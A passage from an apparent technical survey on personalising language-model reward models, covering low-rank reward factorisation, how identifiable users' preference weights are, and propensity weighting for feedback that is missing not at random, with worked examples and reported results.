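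Bose's and Eldagla's groups both use embeddings of 4,096 numbers. With K = 8, the shared basis contains 32,768 numbers and each user adds only 8, whereas separate linear reward models would need 4,096 numbers per user. Bose and colleagues also describe richer versions, in which a small neural network replaces V or developers retrain part of the language model. In these versions, a user's reward is still a weighted sum of K shared scores.

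Computing scores from text also links users who have judged different answers. Earlier, when raters A and B had no items in common, nothing connected their scales. Here, both users' comparisons help determine the same V. But their scales are still disconnected if A compares only code, B compares only poems, and the embeddings of code and poems vary in entirely different directions.

### Fitting the basis, then the weights

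Developers first fit V and the weights of all existing users together. For each comparison, let Δ be the embedding of the chosen answer minus the embedding of the rejected one. The model gives that choice a probability of σ(Δ · V · w_u), and developers search for the V and the weights that minimise

−Σ log σ(Δ · V · w_u),

where the sum runs over all users and all their comparisons. Bose and colleagues divide each user's part of the sum by the number of comparisons that user gave, so someone with 4 comparisons counts as much as someone with 400. Eldagla and colleagues count every comparison equally, which gives frequent raters more influence over the basis.

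The search is difficult because V and w_u are both unknown and multiplied together, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arrange the choices in a table of users and pairs, extract its strongest patterns, and start the search from those. They also add a penalty on large weights. Without this starting point, their results varied much more from run to run. They consider the problem ill-posed unless several users judge the same pairs, and most available datasets lack such overlap.

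When a new user arrives, developers keep V fixed and fit only w_u, which is an ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

A handful of comparisons still does not determine the weights. Suppose K is 8 and a user gives five comparisons whose score differences are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). Some set of weights then agrees with all five choices. Doubling those weights makes all five choices more probable, however large the weights already are, so no finite weights fit best. Developers therefore have to add a rule for choosing the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, while Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative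 and add up to 1. With so few comparisons, the rule can strongly affect what the system infers about the user.

### Many bases, one reward

Even unlimited data would not determine V uniquely, because we can remix its columns just as we could remix the patterns in matrix completion. If we replace V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u, for any invertible K × K matrix R, then

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V w_u,

so every reward and every choice probability stays the same.

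For example, we can replace the brevity and warmth scores with their sum and their difference. Anna's weights change from 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25. Her reward is still brevity + 0.5 × warmth, because 0.75 × (brevity + warmth) + 0.25 × (brevity − warmth) simplifies to that. Ben's weights change from 0.5 and 1.5 to 1 and −0.5, and his reward also stays the same.

This does not affect the model's predictions of choices, but it matters if we want to infer a person's values from the model. Anna's weight of 0.75 on the first column does not mean that she cares about any particular thing, because the column could have been a different mixture. Eldagla and colleagues note that a suitable R can give a column any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing any prediction. They therefore interpret only V w_u, the direction in the embedding that a user's reward follows. Even the distance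 between two users' weights can change with R, so a developer who groups users by their weights may get different groups from equally good fits.

Bose and colleagues' restriction on the weights rules out many of these alternatives, but it also prevents the model from representing some users' rewards. With one column, every user's weight must be 1, so everyone has the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues simulated users with conflicting tastes. The restricted model with one column predicted 51% of held-out choices, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. The restricted model needed a second column to do as well, because it can represent a dislike only through a column that points in the opposite direction.

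### How the designs differ

The idea of inferring a user's tastes from a few comparisons predates the linear model. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over a hidden list of numbers, z. A second network computes the reward from the answer and z. The encoder produces a new user's z directly, so developers do not have to fit anything for her. Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards for different values of z could be on very different scales, so they replaced an answer's raw reward with its average chance of beating other answers.

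In 2025, three groups independently proposed the linear model. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, for low-rank reward modeling. Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF, for personalization via reward factorization, and add a method for choosing which questions to ask a new user. Barreto and colleagues call the shared scores "reward features" and develop a theory of how many raters the developer needs.

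Their theory separates two sources of error. Suppose m randomly chosen raters give n comparisons each. The model's average loss on these data then differs from its true average loss with a variance of

(1/m) × (W/n + B),

where W is the typical variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons and B is the variance between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the W term. If W is 0.10 and B is 0.02, then 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.046 when they come from 10 raters, but only 0.012 when they come from 500 raters. For a fixed budget, Barreto and colleagues' bound is smallest with one comparison per draw of a rater, though they allow the same rater to be drawn again. Someone who gives one comparison and never returns helps to measure the population's average loss, but reveals little about her own K weights.

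*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that users differ only in the final weighted sum. Each user gets a small adjustment to the language model's internal parameters, with a common factor shared across users. On human annotators' comparisons of summaries, they report 74.65% accuracy, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. In return, their guarantee is looser, because it includes an error term that depends on how much users' preferences differ.

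The most recent design, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), again models uncertainty about a user's tastes. It turns each comparison into a bell-shaped distribution over possible tastes and combines these distributions, counting the narrower ones more heavily. It also represents each of the K shared styles as a distribution, and a user gets a larger weight on the styles whose distributions are closer to hers. Computing a new user's weights takes under a millisecond, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for methods that fit the weights.

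Lee and colleagues then make predictions more cautious when the styles disagree. Suppose a user has equal weights on two styles, one favouring answer A by 3 and the other favouring B by 1. The average gap is 1, which would ordinarily give A a 73% chance of being preferred. The variance between the styles is 4, so the method divides the gap by √(1 + π × 4/8), about 1.6, and the chance falls to 65%. A user with these weights gets the same adjustment whether her tastes are poorly known or a thousand comparisons have shown that she values both styles equally, because the variance is 4 in either case.

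The table below lists how much feedback each of the five main designs used and what its developers reported. PersonalLLM is a dataset in which mixtures of ten existing reward models simulate the users.

| Design | Comparisons per user | Source of the choices | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, variational preference learning | 2–8 | Two or four simulated users | Accuracy of 75% against 50% for a single shared model with two users, and 61% against 53% with four |
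| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | 45 for fitting the basis, 9 for a new user | Simulated users from PersonalLLM | Gains over a shared model, but a data error affected the accuracies |
| The same | 100–150 for fitting the basis, 50 for a new user | 40 human annotators of summaries | As above |
| The same | About 4 | 1,286 PRISM participants | As above |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF | 10 | Simulated users with two traits each | Personalised answers beat unpersonalised ones 83% of the time |
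| The same | 15 | 28 human volunteers | Personalised answers beat GPT-4o's 67% of the time |
| Barreto and colleagues, reward features | 10 | 500 simulated users | Accuracy of about 70% |
| Lee and colleagues, variational reward factorization | Up to 9 in a test of small samples | PRISM participants | Accuracy of 61.6% for new users, against 60.2% for a shared model |

These gains are not comparable, because the researchers chose their test pairs differently. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all their simulated users agreed. With two users who always disagree, a shared model can do no better than chance on average, so its 50% follows from the design of the test. Bose and colleagues instead paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, which makes users more likely to agree. In Lee and colleagues' tests on PersonalLLM, a shared model already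 predicted 90.5% of new users' choices even in the setting with the most varied tastes, leaving little room for personalisation to help.

Results on PersonalLLM also show that a correct low-rank assumption does not guarantee accurate predictions for new users. Its users are exact mixtures of ten reward models, so ten shared scores describe all of them perfectly. Yet when Lee and colleagues reran four earlier methods on it, all of them predicted new users' choices less accurately than the shared model did. PReF was 94.4% accurate for users whose comparisons helped fit the basis, but 81.1% accurate for new users. Lee and colleagues' own method reached 95.1% for new users. Since the low-rank assumption holds by construction, the earlier methods must have lost accuracy in estimating the basis or the weights.

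### When the users are varied enough

Developers need users with different tastes to recover a shared basis. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, states this as a condition on the users' weights. Suppose each user gives brevity and warmth equal weight. If the fitted basis overstates an answer's brevity by 1 and understates its warmth by 1, the errors cancel for every user and no comparison will reveal them. If some users care only about brevity and others only about warmth, either error will change somebody's predicted choices.

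A simple sufficient condition is that the average of w_u w_uᵀ over the population, a K × K matrix, has full rank. The users' weights then span every direction of the basis, so any error in the basis affects the reward of at least one user. Kang's condition is weaker, because it requires the weights to span only the directions in which an error could change which response is best for a user.

Kang studies a system that keeps learning while it serves people. Its regret in a round is the reward a user loses when its top-ranked response is not the best one for her. If the diversity condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if it simply refits the model after each round and favours the highest-scoring responses. If the condition fails, worst-case total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner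 in a broad class.

The total can stay bounded because the chance of ranking a wrong response first eventually falls exponentially. If the expected loss in round t were 0.99^t, the total would never exceed 100. If it were 1/t, the total would grow without limit but reach only about 14 after a million rounds. A bounded total can therefore be larger than a logarithmic one over any period that matters in practice. In Kang's simulation, with ten users and ten directions, regret had levelled off by 200,000 rounds, or 20,000 comparisons per user. The theorem describes long-run behaviour and does not guarantee that a handful of comparisons will be enough.

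The logarithmic case is also hard to reconcile with Kang's other assumptions. Kang requires each user's best response to lead the next best by at least a fixed margin. An error in the basis that leaves all current users' rewards unchanged cannot change their best responses. Because of the margin, an error that barely changes their rewards cannot do so either. It is therefore unclear how the condition could fail while the margin holds. Kang's main theorem for a fixed set of logged comparisons lists the margin and some regularity conditions, but not diversity, as separate assumptions.

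Diversity among current users matters more for people who join later. If every current user gives brevity and warmth equal weight, errors in the basis that cancel out for them will not cancel out for a newcomer who cares only about warmth. Fitting her weights cannot correct those errors, no matter how many comparisons she gives, because it leaves the basis unchanged.

Kang also assumes that a known process generates the feedback. In each round, a user and a prompt come from fixed distributions, the system draws a slate of responses from its own policy, and the user always picks one. The policy can change a response's probability only by a bounded factor relative to a reference model, so every response that the reference model could produce can still appear. These assumptions guarantee positivity and rule out nonresponse. Real users write their own prompts and ignore most requests for feedback,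 so they may never make the comparisons that would reveal some of their weights.

### A user who compares only length

Suppose the developers already know the basis perfectly, and it consists of brevity and warmth. A user's weight on brevity is 1. She gives feedback only when two answers are equally warm and one scores a point higher on brevity. Here is how often she would pick the shorter answer under three possible weights on warmth.

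| Her weight on warmth | Equally warm pair, one answer shorter by 1 | One answer shorter by 1 but colder by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73% | 95% |
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |

Her recorded choices all come from the middle column, where the three possibilities give the same probability. Ten such comparisons give a rough estimate of her weight on brevity and a million give a very precise one, but even a million give no information about her weight on warmth. So when a shorter answer is also colder, as in the right-hand column, the system cannot tell whether she would almost always choose it or usually reject it.

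This can happen even if her data are missing at random, for instance if she chooses pairs only by the lengths and warmth scores that the developer records. Positivity still fails for every pair that differs in warmth.

The problem is harder to notice if brevity and warmth always change together. Suppose her weights are 1 for brevity and 2 for warmth, and in every pair she compares, the shorter answer scores one point higher on brevity and half a point lower on warmth. Her reward gap is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so she picks each answer half the time. She looks indifferent, although she cares about both qualities. We can learn only the combination w_brevity − 0.5 × w_warmth from her comparisons, and weights of 0 and 0 fit them as well as her true weights do.

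The software will still output a weight on warmth for the user who compares only equally warm answers. If the developer penalises large weights, as Shenfeld and colleagues do, that weight will be zero. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a population part and a personal part and penalise the personal part. If the two directions are at right angles in the embedding, their method gives her the population's weight on warmth. A method that learns how tastes go together might give her a negative weight because other people who like short answers tend to dislike warm ones. Such guesses may be right on average, but they come from the penalty or from other people, and for someone whose values differ from the majority's, they replace the preference that the system was supposed to learn.

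A developer can avoid this by choosing the questions. Shenfeld and colleagues keep a matrix that records how much information a user's answers have provided about each direction:

H = Σ σ′(gap) φφᵀ + βI.

Here φ is the difference between two answers' K scores, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted gap, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty. After 100 comparisons that differ by one point in brevity alone, with β = 1, the entry for brevity is about 21 and the entry for warmth is still 1. Their method finds the direction with the least information, in this case warmth, and generates two answers that differ along it. In their tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The method works only if the user answers the questions it selects, including those about qualities she would not have mentioned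 on her own.

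## The case for weighting: correcting for which items get rated

Most users will not answer a list of well-chosen questions, so developers have to work with whatever ratings users choose to give. Advocates of weighting correct for the way users chose which items to rate. If a user rates one in five answers of one kind and one in twenty of another, each rating of the first kind can stand for five answers and each rating of the second kind for twenty. Survey statisticians use the same method for samples that over-represent some groups.

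### Chosen songs and random songs

Exposure bias arises because people look for things they expect to enjoy, and because recommender systems show them more of what they enjoyed before. *Offline Recommender Learning Meets Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, 2019) names users' own selection and the system's past recommendations as the two main reasons ratings are missing not at random.

To measure the effect, researchers need ratings of items that users did not choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first published in 2007) reports such ratings from listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. LaunchCast users rated songs from 1 to 5, and their ratings influenced what the service played to them. In August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners each rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. For 5,400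 of these listeners, the researchers compared the ratings of random songs with the ratings the same people had already given while using the service.

Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer among the random songs than among the self-chosen ones. In the version of the data that Saito used, the average rating was 2.89 for self-chosen songs and 1.82 for random ones. The survey setting does not explain the gap, because in about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both before and during the survey, and the two ratings agreed well.

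Marlin and colleagues also asked listeners how often they rated a song they heard, for each of five levels of liking. The researchers used 400 listeners' ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate the chance that a rating of each value would appear in the LaunchCast database. The table matches the five levels of liking to the five ratings.

| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the rating is in the database |
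|---|---|---|
| Hate (1) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 94% | 22.5% |

Listeners said they rate songs they hate almost as often as songs they love, but a loved song was 16 times as likely as a hated one to have a rating in the database. If their self-reports were accurate, most of that difference must come from which songs they heard, because they had steered their stations away from songs they hated. About 65% of them also said that their preferences affect whether they rate a song.

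Schnabel and colleagues created a second data set of this kind. They paid 290 online workers to browse a simulated shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Saito reports average ratings of 2.61 for the coats they had looked at and 2.23 for the random ones, a smaller gap than in the first data set. In 2019, Saito knew of no other real recommendation data with a random test set.

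### Dividing by the propensity

Suppose we want the average of some quantity e over all N cells of the feedback matrix. It could be the squared error of a prediction, or simply 1 for a liked answer and 0 for a disliked one. Let O be 1 if a cell is filled and 0 if it is empty, and let p be the cell's propensity. Inverse propensity weighting estimates the average as

(1/N) × Σ O × e / p.

The weighted estimate is right on average because only O is random and its expected value is p, so each term has expected value p × e / p = e. Schnabel and colleagues point out that this argument requires only the propensity of each cell, so it still holds if giving one rating makes a user more likely to give another.

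The user who saw 1,000 answers gave 100 thumbs up and 25 thumbs down. If her true propensities to rate are 0.2 for answers she likes and 0.05 for answers she dislikes, dividing each count by its propensity gives 100 / 0.2 = 500 liked answers and 25 / 0.05 = 500 disliked ones. Treating her ratings as a random sample gave 800 and 200.

The price of this correction is variance. If users fill cells independently, the variance of the estimate is

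(1/N²) × Σ e² × (1 − p) / p.

The factor (1 − p) / p is 4 for a propensity of 0.2, 19 for 0.05 and 999 for 0.001. In the example, the standard deviation is about 45 for the estimated number of liked answers and about 97 for disliked answers, because the latter estimate is based on 25 ratings that each count twenty times.

The formula also shows why positivity matters. If the user never rates any of the 200 poems among her answers, the poems add nothing to the sum but still count towards N. When e is the error of a prediction, this is equivalent to assuming zero error for every poem.

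To train a reward model, developers multiply each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by 1/p, where p is the probability that the comparison gets rated. Weighting can correct a bias that low-rank completion cannot. Suppose the earlier user, whose mood turns a true value of 3 into a 2 or a 4 equally often, rates a fifth of the 4s and a twentieth of the 2s. Out of 200 answers, we expect 20 ratings of 4 and 5 ratings of 2, which average 3.6. Weighting the 4s by 5 and the 2s by 20 makes each group count as 100 answers, so the average returns to 3. This correction would fail if she never rated the 2s, because there would be no 2s to weight.

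Schnabel and colleagues tested the estimator on a complete table of film ratings, made by filling in the MovieLens data and adjusting the result to a realistic spread of ratings. They then hid 95% of the table so that high ratings were much more likely to remain visible. One set of predictions was perfect except that it gave 5 stars to some films whose true rating was 1. A second set made the same number of mistakes on films whose true rating was 4. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, so the second set was better. Calculated from the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better. With known propensities, the weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026.

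### When the propensities are wrong

In practice, the developer has to estimate the propensities. If a cell's true propensity is p and the developer assumes q, the cell counts p/q times on average instead of once. The table shows the results of applying different assumptions to the same 125 ratings.

| Assumed propensity, liked | Assumed propensity, disliked | Estimated liked | Estimated disliked | Total |
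|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.033 | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 500 | 250 | 750 |

The developer knows the user saw 1,000 answers, so they can reject the last row. The other three rows add up to 1,000 but give liked shares of 50%, 80% and 25%. Checking the total therefore catches some mistakes, but it doesn't help the developer choose between accounts that already fitted the record before weighting.

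An error of a given size distorts the estimate more when the propensity is small. Setting the propensity of liked answers 0.025 too low raises their estimated number from 500 to 571. The same error for disliked answers, whose propensity is smaller, raises theirs from 500 to 1,000. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that overestimating small propensities can be worthwhile, because it reduces variance at the expense of some bias.

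Propensity clipping does this by replacing every propensity below a threshold M with M, as *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) describes. With a threshold of 0.1, each thumbs down in the example counts ten times instead of twenty. The standard deviation for disliked answers falls from 97 to 49, but their expected number also falls, to 250. Clipping works poorly here because half of all answers lie below the threshold. It helps more when a few cells have extremely small propensities. In *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism*, Mao, Wong and Chen (2018) found that the largest estimated propensity in the Yahoo! data was about 24,000 times the smallest. They re-estimate the propensities under a tighter limit on how much these can vary, rather than clipping them, and report better results in both theory and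 tests.

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Suppose the user gives 30 thumbs down instead of 25. The weighted counts are then 500 liked and 600 disliked answers, a total of 1,100, which is 110% of the answers she saw. Dividing by 1,100 gives shares of 45% and 55%. Self-normalisation adds a small bias but often reduces the variance, and it removes any error that scales all propensities by the same factor. It does not change which reward model fits best, because it divides every candidate's score by the same number.

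### A second model as insurance

Doubly robust estimation adds a model that guesses e for every cell, whether or not the cell is filled. Calling the guess g, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ [g + O × (e − g) / q].

The doubly robust estimator starts from a guess for every item and uses the weighted ratings only to correct those guesses. Its bias is (1/N) × Σ (p/q − 1) × (e − g), where N is the number of items, p is the true probability that an item gets rated, q is the estimate of p, e is the true value, and g is the guess. Each term is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either q or g is right.

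Suppose the model predicts a 0.8 chance that the user likes each answer, which gives a starting total of 800 liked answers. With the correct propensities, the thumbs up add 100 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 100 and the thumbs down subtract 25 × 0.8 / 0.05 = 400. This gives the correct total of 500, even though the predictions were wrong. If the predictions are exactly right and the propensities are wrong, the total is still 500 because there is nothing to correct. But if the predictions are 0.8 and the developer also assumes a propensity of 0.125 throughout, the thumbs up add 160, the thumbs down subtract 160, and the total stays at 800.

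When both models are only approximately right, the estimate can still be accurate because its error depends on the product of their errors. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) gives the general rule that the estimate reaches the usual accuracy if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 observations, that means an error below about 0.1 in each model, which makes the product less than about 0.01.

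Doubly robust estimation needs only one of its two models to be right, but both can fail for the same reason. In the example, both the guess of 0.8 and the propensity of 0.125 come from treating the ratings as a random sample. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proves that plain weighting and doubly robust estimation are both biased when something unrecorded affects both the rating and the decision to give it. Using a few random ratings only to tune the two models does not remove the bias, so the paper builds those ratings into the training objective.

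### What happens without a random sample

Schnabel and colleagues reported large gains from weighting on the Yahoo! songs. Ordinary matrix factorisation, which fits a low-rank table to the self-chosen ratings, had a mean squared error of 1.891 on the randomly selected songs, compared with 0.989 with weights. On the coats, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093.

The two experiments obtained their propensities differently. For the coats, the researchers predicted who would rate what from recorded features, such as the worker's age and the coat's colour. For the songs, they used Bayes' rule:

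P(rated | value v) = P(value v | rated) × P(rated) / P(value v).

The developer can estimate the first two quantities on the right from self-chosen ratings. The last one, the share of all songs that listeners would give the value v, requires a random sample. The researchers estimated it from 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700.

For the user with 125 ratings, the rule gives a propensity for liked answers of 0.8 × 0.125 / L, where L is the share of answers she likes. But L is what the weights were meant to help estimate. The main criticism of the whole approach is that if the decision to rate depends on the rating itself, the developer cannot learn the propensities from found data without a random sample or some further assumption about how people choose what to rate.

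Saito measured how much this matters by running the same methods with and without ratings of randomly chosen songs. Four ways of estimating propensities used only ratings of songs that users chose themselves. The table gives the squared errors on the randomly chosen songs, shown as a range where those four ways produced different errors.

| Method | Propensities from self-chosen data | Propensities from a random sample |
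|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 1.73–1.87 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 1.79–1.97 | 0.97 |

The error was 1.83 without any weights, so weights learned from observational data barely reduced it and sometimes increased it. Saito's own method reached an error of 1.29. It uses no propensities and instead penalises predictions that behave differently on rated cells than on randomly drawn ones.

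Marlin and colleagues had faced the same problem earlier. They modelled the ratings together with the chance that a rating of each value appears. With the chances in the first table, estimated from 400 listeners outside the test, the average absolute error on random songs was 0.71, against 1.21 for the same model without the correction. When the model had to learn the chances itself, with the random-sample estimates only as a prior, it still beat the uncorrected model but never came close to 0.71. It tended to treat almost every missing rating as a 2.

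A random sample helps less with ranking items than with predicting their ratings. Saito also scored how well each method ranked the random songs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The unweighted model scored 0.772, weighting with found propensities 0.791, and weighting with a random sample 0.794. Much of the improvement in squared error therefore probably comes from correcting the overall level of the predictions. The two averages differ by 1.07 stars, and predictions that were all too high by that amount would have a squared error of at least 1.14. For a reward function that chooses between answers, the order matters more than the level, so the gains in squared error on Yahoo! overstate how much weighting would help.

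Schnabel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that estimated propensities need only be more accurate than assuming the same one for every cell. In their simulations, weighting beat the unweighted method even when they shrank the random sample until the propensities were very inaccurate, though they never removed the sample completely. Their results also support a practical reply to the criticism, which is that a small random sample can correct a large body of self-chosen ratings. The Yahoo! correction used about 2,700 random ratings to reweight roughly 300,000 others. However, it gave all listeners the same five propensities, so someone who rates mainly to complain would get the wrong weights.

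### Reading the pattern of gaps

Other researchers try to learn the propensities from the missing data. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, Charlin and colleagues, 2015) does this for clicks, where a user may not have clicked on an item because she never saw it. *SamWalker++* (2020) describes the model in two steps. The user first sees the item with some probability. If she sees it, she clicks with a probability that depends on her taste, and if she doesn't, there is no click.

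For each missing click, the program then estimates the chance that the user saw the item. Suppose a user sees half of all items. If she would click on a certain item 80% of the time after seeing it, the absence of a click means there is only a 17% chance that she saw it. If she would click 10% of the time, the chance is 47%. The program alternates between estimating exposure in this way and refitting tastes, with more weight on cells whose items the user probably saw. This gives more weight to often-seen items, whereas inverse propensity weighting gives more to rarely seen ones. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) shows that the resulting estimate of the average error over all cells is biased.

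Clicks alone do not separate how likely a user is to see an item from how likely they are to click on it once they see it. A user who sees an item 50% of the time and clicks on 20% of those occasions has the same 10% click rate as one who sees it 10% of the time and always clicks. To distinguish these cases, the model needs structure such as shared tastes or a link between exposure and a user's location.

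Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, assume instead that the propensities follow a few shared patterns, as tastes do. They replace each filled cell with a 1 and each empty cell with a 0 to make a table called the mask. The mask has no gaps, because a developer always knows whether a rating exists. One user's mask has only one yes or no per item, but the masks of users with similar habits help estimate that user's propensities. Ma and Chen fit the mask with the method that Davenport and colleagues developed for yes-or-no ratings, and use the fitted probabilities to weight the ratings.

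The average squared error of the estimated propensities is provably at most 4eτ(1/√m + 1/√n) for m users and n items, where e is about 2.718 and τ limits the combined strength of the patterns. The bound shrinks slowly toward zero as the table grows. With a million users, a million items and τ = 1, it still allows a typical error of 0.15. That is large compared with the share of the Yahoo! table that users had filled in, which was under 2%.

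On the coat data, the weights left one standard method's error almost unchanged (0.999 against 1.000), lowered another's from 1.064 to 0.998, and raised a third's from 1.168 to 1.471. Propensities predicted from recorded features, which had helped Schnabel and colleagues on the same data, raised the first method's error to 1.025. Ma and Chen also assume that users fill cells independently and that no propensity is zero. Saito doubts that the coat data has no zero propensities, since men and women rated only coats made for their own sex.

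### Can structure replace a random sample?

*Matrix Completion with Data-Dependent Missingness Probabilities* (Bhattacharya and Chatterjee, 2021) gives the best reply to the main criticism. It lets the propensity be an unknown function f of the cell's true value, so people can be more likely to rate items they like. Its method still recovers the whole table as the table grows, provided that the rank stays bounded, f is smooth, and f is not zero at any value that occurs.

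The method first puts a 0 in each empty cell, so that a cell with true value v has an expected content of v × f(v), where f(v) is the probability that the cell is rated. It smooths this table by keeping only its strong patterns. It then estimates f(v) by smoothing the mask, a table with 1 for each rated cell and 0 for each empty one, in the same way, and divides the first smoothed table by the second. Smoothing the mask works because a smooth function of a low-rank table is itself approximately low rank, which is the key step in the proof. In simulations with 500 rows and columns and a rank of 4, the squared error was 0.007, against 0.060 for a method that assumes equal propensities. Because the method also estimates f, it can show whether people rate selectively.

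Suppose that half of the user's 1,000 answers are code and half are poems, and that she and thousands of similar users like all the code and none of the poems. If they are more likely to rate what they like, the group might rate 20% of the code and 5% of the poems. If liking doesn't affect what they rate, the group will rate 12.5% of both. We can't distinguish these cases from her record alone, so the extra information comes from the group's mask, which records which answers its members rated.

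In this case, however, the group's ratings of code are all thumbs up and its ratings of poems all thumbs down, so ordinary low-rank completion would get the tastes right without weights. Now suppose that each user likes a random half of the answers, depending on mood. Every answer then has the same propensity, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, just as it would if users rated regardless of liking. The estimated propensities are therefore all 0.125, and the weighted estimate is 800 liked answers when the true number is 500. Ma and Chen, Mao and colleagues, and Bhattacharya and Chatterjee all exclude this case by assuming that the decision to rate can depend on a user's settled taste, but not on the chance element in how she experienced a particular item.

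Learned weights are therefore most reliable when they would be least necessary if tastes were exactly low rank. Real tastes are only roughly low rank, so the weights can still be useful. An unweighted model will then mainly fit the kinds of items that people often rate, while weighting spreads its accuracy over the whole table. Mao and colleagues prove a better guarantee for weighting with the true propensities than earlier work had for unweighted fitting.

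Work from 2025 and 2026 still depends on good propensities. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls setting them a major challenge. Studies of clicks, it notes, commonly derive them from an item's popularity by a simple formula, which gives every user the same propensity for an item. *PUID* (2026) adds that propensities estimated from recorded variables differ from the true ones when an unrecorded variable also matters. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that allows for such errors. It assumes a limit on how far each estimated propensity can be from the truth and trains the model for the worst case within that limit. The developer still has to choose the limit, just as we had to assume that the user was at most four times as likely to rate one kind of answer as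 the other.

Two recent papers still model which items get rated, but without using weights. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that weighting is too unstable when users fill few cells. They jointly model the ratings and which cells are filled, giving each user one list of numbers that partly determines both. Some of these numbers can affect only the rating, as the quality of a film's camerawork does, and others only the decision to rate, as the film's availability on the user's streaming service does. For a user with ten ratings, the choice of items she rated is then further evidence about her tastes. The method predicted missing entries substantially better than its competitors on simulated and real data.

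*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume positivity. To predict Ben's rating of a poem, the method finds people who rated both that poem and a set of other items that Ben rated. It then mixes their ratings as in the earlier calculation for a missing block, but with a new set of neighbours for each empty cell. In noise-free simulations where users mostly rated films they strongly liked or disliked, the method had considerably smaller errors than two standard methods with propensity corrections. But it too assumes that, once we know the hidden tastes, the noise in a rating is unrelated to whether the rating exists, which Agarwal and colleagues call "fundamentally untestable".

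Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that annotators see some responses more often than others and that their judgements may be missing not at random. They list explicit models of the missing data as an open research direction. Unlike a radio station's developer, a chatbot's developer can log which answers each user was shown, and so needs to model only whether the user rates an answer, not whether they saw it.

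## Weighting methods for clicks, copies and thumbs in chatbots

A chatbot's log records every answer a user saw, but few have a reaction. Developers want to learn from these reactions because the alternative, paying annotators to compare answers, is expensive and measures the annotators' preferences instead of the users'. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators who follow written guidelines often have different priorities from everyday users. Cai and Li (2025) add in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which may concern subjects the annotators don't know. Most user feedback concerns single answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that comparisons are harder to collect in a product because the user has to read two answers.

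### Most answers get no reaction

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers averaged 97 turns each and gave a thumb up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. That is about one rating for every two developers. On Meta's chatbot, where users can press on an answer to leave a heart, Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of messages. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that visitors to an earlier public chatbot liked 3.4% to 4% of its turns. When crowdworkers reviewed some of those visitors' reactions, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The disagreements could be due to careless clicks or real differences in taste.

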